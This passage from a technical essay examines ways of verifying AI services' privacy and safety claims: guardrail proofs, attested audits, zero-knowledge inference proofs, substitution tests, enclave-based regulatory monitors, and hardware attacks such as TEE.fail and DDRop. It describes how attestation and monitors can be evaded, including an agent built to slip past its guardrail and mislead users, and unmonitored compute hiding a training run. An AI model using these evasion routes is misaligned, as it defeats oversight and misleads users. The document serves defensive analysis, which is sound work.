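where 0.46 is the share of unsafe texts that the guardrail missed and 0.89 is the share of safe texts that it let through. In the test, 13% of the texts that passed were unsafe, which implies that *u* was about 22%. The guardrail therefore reduced the share of unsafe texts from about 22% to 13%. If only 1% of texts were unsafe to begin with, it would reduce the share to about 0.5%. Proving that the guardrail ran doesn't improve any of these numbers.

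A dishonest developer could make the guardrail fail more often than these averages suggest. Because the guardrail is open source, the developer can study it and design an agent whose harmful answers it will miss. Jin and colleagues give the example of a financial news agent that misleads its users while presenting valid proofs. They write that proof-of-guardrail "should not yet be interpreted or advertised as proof of safety". Since most users can't judge a guardrail from its code, they advise users to demand proofs for guardrails that researchers have tested and recommend. A wrapper that applied fixed rules, such as CaMeL's policy checks, would avoid a classifier's errors, although its author could still write a bad rule.

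The test setup also relied on machines outside the enclave. The wrapper sent text to Llama Guard through OpenRouter, and the agent used its own model, GPT-5.1, through an outside API. The attestation identifies the code that made these calls, but it can't show that Llama Guard produced the returned verdict. The outside services could also have stored the text they received. Jin and colleagues leave the verifier to decide whether to trust these services.

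### Attesting a test result

An enclave can also certify how a model performed in a test. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a design in which an auditor loads test code and questions into an enclave and the developer loads the model, without either seeing the other's material. The enclave runs the test and signs a statement that links the score to hashes of the model, the code and the questions.

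When a user later sends a prompt to the model in another enclave, the answer comes with a signed link to the same model and score. A company therefore can't have one model tested and then pass off another as the tested one. Keeping the questions secret also makes it harder to train a model for the test.

The prototype ran a compressed 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on Nitro enclaves, which had no graphics processor. It cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with $2.61 on an ordinary processor without an enclave and $0.12 on a graphics processor. The enclave roughly doubled the cost, and the lack of a graphics processor accounted for most of the rest. Newer hardware largely removes this problem. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) ran a similar model on an NVIDIA H100 and found that enclave protection reduced total output by less than 3% when 64 requests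 ran at once.

A test score can't show whether the program around the model saves users' text. Schnabl and colleagues deal with storage separately by giving each session a fresh enclave with cleared memory and no permanent disk.

### Attesting a property of secret code

Many companies won't publish their source code, so outsiders can't tell what a matching measurement stands for. Imamura (2026), in *Attestable Audit*, proposes letting automated tools inspect the secret code inside an enclave and sign what they find. The method uses two certificates for source code *S*:

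build certificate: H(*S*), H(build settings), *m*_B

audit certificate: H(*S*), H(build settings), audit settings, verdict

Here *m*_B is the measurement of the finished program. The verifier confirms that the running program has this measurement and that both certificates contain the same two hashes. These checks show that the running program came from the source code that received the verdict. The programs that build and audit the code must be public, because otherwise the verifier would have to trust those programs without being able to inspect them.

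One property Imamura mentions is statelessness, which in a chat service would mean keeping nothing from one request to the next. Another is that confidential inputs never flow to untrusted outputs. Verifying these properties would come close to verifying a claim that "nothing is recorded", and the operator wouldn't have to show anyone the code.

The value of a verdict depends on the tool that produced it. A formal proof can establish a property under stated assumptions, while fuzzing, which runs a program on many generated inputs, shows only that no failure occurred during the test. A developer could also run many audits and present only the favourable ones, so Imamura advises verifiers to specify in advance which audit they require. Even then, an audit of the program alone doesn't cover libraries that it loads while running.

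Imamura also recommends that a neutral party host the auditing enclave, because a developer with physical access to the machine might be able to forge a certificate. The prototype does much less than the proposal describes. It checks a Python script for syntax errors and common security flaws, then signs the result. It doesn't test for statelessness or demonstrate the whole chain from source code to running program.

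### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof can confirm a computation without relying on trusted hardware. The provider first publishes a commitment to the model's weights *W*, which is a short fingerprint that fixes them without revealing them. With each answer *y* to a request *x*, it then supplies a proof that

*y* = F(*W*, *x*),

where F is the model's exact computation. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the weights.

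*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) explains how such proofs work. The prover writes the computation as equations over a finite set of numbers, such as the integers modulo a prime. Much of a language model's work is matrix multiplication, in which every entry of the result is a long sum. A method called sumcheck reduces a sum of 2^*n* terms to *n* short rounds. In each round the prover sends a simple polynomial, the verifier replies with a random number as a challenge, and the remaining problem halves. A sum of about a billion terms takes 30 rounds. A prover who started with a false total would almost certainly fail one of the challenges.

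These proofs were very slow until recently. *DiFR* (2025) cites a system that needed 803 seconds for one pass through a 13-billion-parameter model. At that rate, a 2,000-token answer would take about 18 days. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) proves a 4,096-token sequence from a 32-billion-parameter model in 92.5 seconds on one graphics processor. This costs about 6 cents and takes 41 to 50 times as long as computing the tokens. Anthropic's FlashProve, which Solberg compares with Sable, handles about 111 tokens a second for the 400-billion-parameter Llama 4 Maverick.

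A Sable proof covers a whole reply but is not zero-knowledge, so Sable suits models whose weights are already public. FlashProve hides the weights, but by default each proof checks only the token that follows a passage of text. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) extends the approach to complete API responses, including hidden prompts and tool calls.

The proof applies to an exact integer version of the model, because ordinary floating-point results vary slightly between machines. In one of Solberg's tests, the integer version's top choice for the next token matched the original model's at 86% of positions. The proof therefore covers what customers receive only if the provider serves them the integer version.

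Xia and colleagues warn that a provider could choose weights that make a large model do only the work of a much smaller one, and the proof would still be valid. Someone therefore has to show that the commitment is to weights people have reason to trust. The provider also still reads each prompt, and could save them all and still produce valid proofs. Wang (2026) states in *NanoZK* that the system hides the weights from the verifier but not the prompt from the provider.

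*Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (Gabbay, 2026) proposes attaching to an agent's action a proof that it satisfies a formal policy. This could help with the claim that "nothing is changed" if the service receiving the actions rejected any without a valid proof. Otherwise, the agent could carry out a forbidden action without a proof.

### Tests for a substituted model

Customers who get neither attestations nor proofs can still compare a provider's answers with those of a trusted copy of the model. Cai and colleagues tested how well this comparison detects a provider that secretly uses a cheaper model.

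In earlier research, classifiers that recognise a model by its style could tell entirely different models apart with about 98% accuracy. When Cai and colleagues used them to distinguish models from compressed versions of themselves, accuracy was about 50%, no better than guessing. Asking a model for its name was also unreliable, because the provider can instruct it to give a different one.

Another test compares the statistical distribution of the answers with the distribution expected from the advertised model. A provider can weaken this test by using the substitute for only some requests:

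P_actual = *p* · P_advertised + (1 − *p*) · P_substitute.

When a fifth of the answers came from the substitute, the test raised an alarm about 5% of the time, as often as it would for an honest provider.

The probabilities that a model assigns to its tokens are stronger evidence, but they vary somewhat between machines, and some providers don't reveal them. A provider might also recognise common test questions and send only those to the genuine model. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026), which addresses partial substitution, evaluates a test on 16 models from 10 families and estimates what share of the answers came from a substitute.

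Such tests matter when a restriction depends on a particular model, as the guardrail in Jin and colleagues' experiment depended on Llama Guard. The tests can't reveal whether the provider keeps a log, and neither could the repeated requests that Dittmar and colleagues sent to Apple's service.

### What evidence about one answer leaves open

Proof-of-guardrail and zero-knowledge proofs both show that a certain computation produced a certain answer. Restrictions such as "nothing is recorded" and "nothing is changed" also apply to programs that produced no answer, which these proofs don't cover.

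Suppose a developer runs two copies of an agent with the same mailbox password. One copy runs inside the wrapper, answers the user and provides valid proofs. The other runs on an ordinary server and deletes messages. The first copy's proofs don't cover those deletions, and inference receipts have the same limitation.

The evidence is much stronger if it also covers who has access. If only the measured wrapper held the mailbox password, the second copy couldn't log in. Encrypting requests to the enclave's key limits access to their text in the same way.

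An answer without a proof also gives users no evidence that the guardrail ran. The Telegram bot supplies attestations only when a user asks for one or when it treats a question as important, so a developer could leave the guardrail out of other conversations. An app that rejected every answer without a valid proof would protect its own user from this.

### Enclaves for regulators

Regulators may need to know that a company applies its safety checks to all users, but reading everyone's conversations would seriously invade their privacy. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, argues that enclaves could make reading them unnecessary. A rule could require every request to pass through attested software that applies safety filters and access controls and logs limited information about each use. An auditor would inspect this software, then check its attestations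 much as a customer's app does, without seeing the conversations.

This is a strong argument, because examining one program is less intrusive than examining millions of chats. Regulators could also reuse much of the work companies already do to build attested services for selling private AI. Outsiders could use the same checks to see whether a government was misusing AI for surveillance. But a service under such a rule could no longer promise that "nothing is recorded" without an exception for the audit log.

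*KNOX* (Duddu, Caulfield and He, 2026) describes a working version built for the European Union's AI Act. The act requires member states to provide regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised settings for testing AI systems before they go on sale. For each task, KNOX lists the expected tool calls, the permitted system calls and the privacy law that applies. A monitor inside the enclave compares each of the agent's actions with this list and blocks any that don't match. It adds every action and decision to a signed record in which each entry depends on the previous one, so nobody can remove a step without detection. Several regulators can check the record independently without seeing the model's weights.

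The attestations added less than 1% to the running time. KNOX's record covers the whole run, including blocked actions, so it gives a regulator much more than a proof about a single answer would. However, a language model judges whether an action complies with privacy law, and it can make mistakes, as Llama Guard did. Duddu and colleagues also exclude physical attacks on the machine.

No record made inside an enclave can cover work done elsewhere. Gloria Z points out that an operator could start a second virtual machine without any monitoring on the same hardware, and the first would have no way to detect it. Even a small gap could matter for a treaty that limits the training of powerful models. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 graphics processors, each performing 10^15 operations a second, and the operator hides 1% of this capacity:

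100 × 10^15 = 10^17 operations per second

10^24 / 10^17 = 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days

The threshold of 10^24 operations comes from a treaty proposed by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation whose fellowship supported Gloria Z's work. An audit that accounted for 99% of the computing power could therefore miss a forbidden training run lasting four months.

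Inspectors could look for hidden work by measuring electricity use and network traffic, or by rerunning randomly chosen jobs to check whether the company declared them accurately. They could also require a chip to finish a calculation within a short time limit that it can meet only if it already holds the declared model in memory. Gloria Z thinks a combination of such methods might work but says no settled design exists.

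Gloria Z's biggest concern is the root of trust, since a few chip makers create or certify the hardware keys. The danger is greater under a treaty than in ordinary business, because a government may have influence over a chip maker in its own country. Gloria Z has some hope for open chip designs such as OpenTitan, which outsiders can inspect. An open design would show how a chip is supposed to protect its key, but users would still have to trust whoever put the key in it.

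## TEE.fail and the physical security of enclaves

On 28 October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published TEE.fail, an attack that extracts signing keys from enclaves on current servers. The attack requires physical access to the machine, but the equipment cost less than $1,000, and hobbyists could buy it second-hand. According to *TEE.fail*, by Chuang, Seto and colleagues, earlier work had put the price at about $170,000, and services that rely on enclaves had often dismissed physical attacks as expensive laboratory exercises.

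### What the researchers obtained

Chuang and colleagues extracted attestation keys from Intel machines with the status "UpToDate", the highest level of trust in Intel's system. With such a key, they could sign a report about any software, on any computer, without using an enclave.

TEE.fail extracted signing keys from a program running in a protected virtual machine on AMD's Zen 5 server processors, despite a recent AMD feature meant to stop related attacks. These were the program's own keys, not the ones AMD's chips use for attestation, but the enclave should have kept them secret.

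The researchers also presented an NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own, which let them run workloads on a graphics processor without any protection and still pass NVIDIA's check. One of the applications they broke was a language model front end built with Phala's dstack software. Phala also operates the gateway on Venice's route, which depends on Intel's attestation, so fixing the faults Bednar found there would not remove this risk.

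Two related attacks, Battering RAM and WireTap, had appeared a few weeks earlier, both on servers with an older type of memory. According to KU Leuven, one of the universities involved, Battering RAM used a device costing less than 50 euros to extract sensitive data from protected Intel and AMD servers. WireTap extracted an attestation key from SGX, Intel's older enclave technology, in under 45 minutes, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an employee of the blockchain company Ritual.

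### What a valid signature is worth

An attacker who has a copy of the hardware's signing key can sign the published reference value, the user's random number and the hash of the attacker's own encryption key. Every check in the user's app then passes, and the app encrypts the user's question with the attacker's key, so the attacker can read it. The signature no longer shows that the named code ran inside protected hardware.

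An operator that promises to record nothing could therefore save every chat on an ordinary server while its users' apps reported a verified enclave. Reading the published code would not reveal this, because the server would be running different code. The operator would not have to tamper with the servers in its data centre, since a key taken from one machine can sign reports for another.

The loss can be expressed with the same kind of ratio as the weight of a self-report. Let *q* be the chance that an operator without a working enclave could present a forged attestation. If a genuine enclave always passes the checks, then

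P(valid attestation | enclave) / P(valid attestation | no enclave) = 1 / *q*.

A valid attestation multiplies the odds in favour of the operator's claim by 1,000 if *q* is 0.1%, but only doubles them if *q* is 50%.

The value of *q* depends mostly on how easily the operator can reach the hardware. A company that owns its servers can open one at any time, while a developer who rents a machine in someone else's guarded building would struggle to do so.

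The provider's size also makes some difference. At a large cloud company, several people would probably know about the equipment and the work on a live server, and any of them could reveal it. At a provider with a few racks, one person might be able to carry out the attack alone.

### Flaws in software and flaws in chips

Apple and Meta could fix the flaws in their services by releasing new software. But if an attacker steals a hardware key, they can forge an attestation for software that isn't running, and updating that software doesn't prevent the forgery.

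Some attacks on the hardware require no physical access. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack that extracts the root secret behind the attestation keys of EPYC Milan, an older AMD server chip. Anyone with that secret can also derive the keys for newer firmware, which is the danger Hess and colleagues warned Meta about.

*Mior* (2026), another software-only attack, lets a hostile host forge valid attestation reports on AMD's SEV-SNP. Physical security does not prevent such attacks, because the operator already controls the host's software. Firmware updates can often fix such flaws, but any secrets copied before the update remain exposed.

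### What the makers promise

Intel's security announcement *TEE.fail* (2025) states that the research does not change the company's position that such physical attacks are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says that AMD plans no mitigations for the same reason.

The following month, Intel (2025) published a technical paper on what its memory protection covers. TDX can run in a default mode or in a stronger mode that also checks the integrity of encrypted memory.

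| Protection | Software attacks, both modes | Physical attacks, default mode | Physical attacks, stronger mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps data secret | Yes | Partial | Partial |
| Detects altered data | Yes | No | Partial |
| Detects old data presented as new | Yes | No | No |

"Partial" secrecy protects against someone who sees the encrypted memory once, for example after switching off the machine, but not against someone who can observe it as the data changes.

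In September 2026, a new attack exploited the gap in the table's last row. In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) used a device that costs $159 in parts and takes an attacker one brief visit to install. On Intel TDX, they launched their own virtual machine and obtained a valid attestation that gave it the measurement of trusted software. The chip signed the false measurement itself, and no key left it. Intel's stronger mode does not prevent this attack.

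The makers have therefore been fairly open about the limits of their technology, at least in technical documents, but they describe its purpose more generously. Writing for Intel in *Safeguarding Foundational Technologies*, Valamehr (2026) says that TDX aims to protect sensitive workloads even against "malicious insiders". An insider might misuse a password or open a server, but the full protection promised in the technical paper covers only password misuse. In *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, the security expert Schneier (2025) accepts that the attacks require physical access but answers that this is "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against".

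AI services promise more than the chip makers do. Meta promises that not even Meta can read an Incognito Chat, and NEAR AI claims that an operator cannot read an intact enclave. Chuang and colleagues note that the makers design server enclaves for data centres and rely on the operator for physical security, while many services use them so that nobody has to trust the operator. Intel can reasonably exclude an attack it cannot prevent, but a service that promises protection from its own operator cannot, because it is offering users a protection that the chip maker never offered it. SecurityWeek reported that after Battering RAM, Intel urged its customers to protect their machines physically, but chatbot users cannot do this because they don't control the servers.

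### Prospects for better hardware

Intel told Chuang and colleagues that it cannot fix the memory encryption on existing processors with a microcode update (a change to a chip's internal instructions). Its earlier enclaves for personal computers used stronger encryption but covered at most 512 megabytes. On server processors, Intel gave up some of that protection to cover up to a terabyte, which large AI models need. Programs can make their secrets harder to recognise by mixing in fresh random values each time they write to memory. Intel notes that this takes extra storage. It also would not stop an attack like DDRop, which does not depend on reading secrets.

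The changes announced by late 2026 do not close the gap in physical security. Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids* reports that Intel will drop SGX after its Diamond Rapids processors and concentrate on TDX, which TEE.fail and DDRop both broke. The article also mentions new protection for connected devices and against quantum computers. TechPowerUp's *AMD Advances Built-in Protection from Physical Attacks for Security-Critical Systems* reports that AMD announced chips with built-in resistance to physical attacks in November, but these belong to its Versal line, not the EPYC processors that run enclaves in data centres.

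### Guarded sites

Without a fix, the obvious defence is to keep attackers away from the machines. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* describes Google's data centres as having armed guards, biometric checks and six layers of physical access control, and Amazon's and Microsoft's as comparable. An outsider is unlikely to get attack equipment into such a site.

A remote user also needs evidence that the machine is in such a building, and the three companies differ in what they provide. Microsoft's attestation includes a certificate showing that the machine is part of Azure. When the essay appeared in 2026, Google's standard attestation for protected virtual machines had no equivalent, so somebody could run Google's published firmware at home and produce evidence that looked the same. AWS signs the attestations for its Nitro enclaves itself, but Nitro lacks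 the kind of memory encryption Intel and AMD use and does not protect against an AWS insider with physical access.

All three arrangements again require trust in the company that runs the building. This may be acceptable if that company is not the one making the claim. The developer of Jin and colleagues' Telegram bot rents a Nitro enclave from Amazon, whose guards keep the developer away from the hardware. Apple's expansion into Google's data centres creates a similar separation. But if a cloud company promises not to record conversations with its own chatbot, the guards work for the company whose promise is being checked.

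### Lists of authorised machines

Ordinary attestation identifies a chip's type and software but not its location, which is a weakness even when the operator is honest. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports research showing that an attacker can divert a connection meant for a legitimate server to a compromised machine. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented the attack. An attacker could therefore use one compromised machine outside a guarded building to receive connections meant for the servers inside. Meta's Private Processing is among the affected systems.

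*TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) proposes that the organisation managing a group of servers sign a certificate for each processor's unique number, so that verifiers can accept only approved chips. The verifier performs the normal attestation, then checks that the number in the evidence matches a certificate. A key stolen from a server bought elsewhere would fail this check, because the chip maker's certificate ties the key to that server's processor number, which the organisation has not certified. The additional check took about 5 milliseconds on Intel machines.

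Intel has a similar scheme for its processors, called Platform Ownership Endorsements, and AMD can give registered cloud companies an attestation key that identifies them. Chuang and colleagues report that several blockchain projects have, since TEE.fail, started to use location checks and lists of chips.

The list proves only who vouches for the machine. Sakurai excludes attackers who can physically reach the organisation's own servers, and leaves the organisation to guard them. If the operator draws up the list, as Apple and Meta do for theirs, it stops outsiders from impersonating the service but doesn't stop a dishonest operator from attacking a chip already on the list. A landlord or an independent inspector could keep the list instead, but would have to notice if the operator later opened a machine. One inspection before the server enters service would not be enough, because DDRop needs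 only brief physical access.

### Revoking stolen keys

A verifier can reject every signature made with a key it knows was stolen, but the theft is hard to detect. Battering RAM leaves no trace, according to KU Leuven, and an operator that extracted a key to deceive its users would be unlikely to report it. Revocation is useful mainly after researchers disclose a key, an honest company discovers a break-in, or someone detects a forged report.

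Intel normally deals with security flaws by updating the trusted components and letting verifiers reject machines that lack the updates, according to its *Platform Security Guidance*. This doesn't work against TEE.fail because the vulnerable machines were already up to date. Intel's announcement on TEE.fail does not mention revoking the keys the researchers extracted.

An organisation with its own list can act faster. In Sakurai's system, it can withdraw a machine's certificate without waiting for the chip maker, and checking the list of withdrawn certificates adds less than a millisecond to verification. A factory reset can also give an Intel machine a new identity under Platform Ownership Endorsements, so reports forged under the old identity no longer match a current endorsement. Both measures help an honest operator recover from an attack by someone else. If the operator is dishonest,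 another party must hold the power to revoke, and that party still needs a reason to use it.

A chip attacked with DDRop poses another problem for revocation. Its key is still secret, so a verifier has to reject every report from that machine, including genuine ones.

### More than one maker or operator

Requiring signatures from two chip makers, as Apple plans for some components on Google Cloud, could force an attacker to defeat both makers' systems. In the NVIDIA attack described in TEE.fail, however, defeating Intel's system was enough. The verifier received evidence from both systems, but the forged Intel report concealed that the NVIDIA attestation came from a different computer. Requiring two signatures prevents this only if each can be tied to the same machine without relying on the other.

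Using several operators reduces the reliance on any single one, but the benefit depends on the restriction. Suppose three independent operators run the same agent, and each has a 5% chance of being dishonest and able to forge an attestation. If an action goes ahead only when all three agree, a forbidden change requires all three to cheat:

0.05³ = 0.0125%

If each operator sees the user's text, one cheat is enough to record it:

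1 − 0.95³ ≈ 14.3%

Adding operators therefore strengthens a claim that nothing is changed but weakens a claim that nothing is recorded. Multiparty computation removes this disadvantage because the operators work jointly on fragments of the data and none of them holds the whole text, but it adds considerable delay and network traffic.
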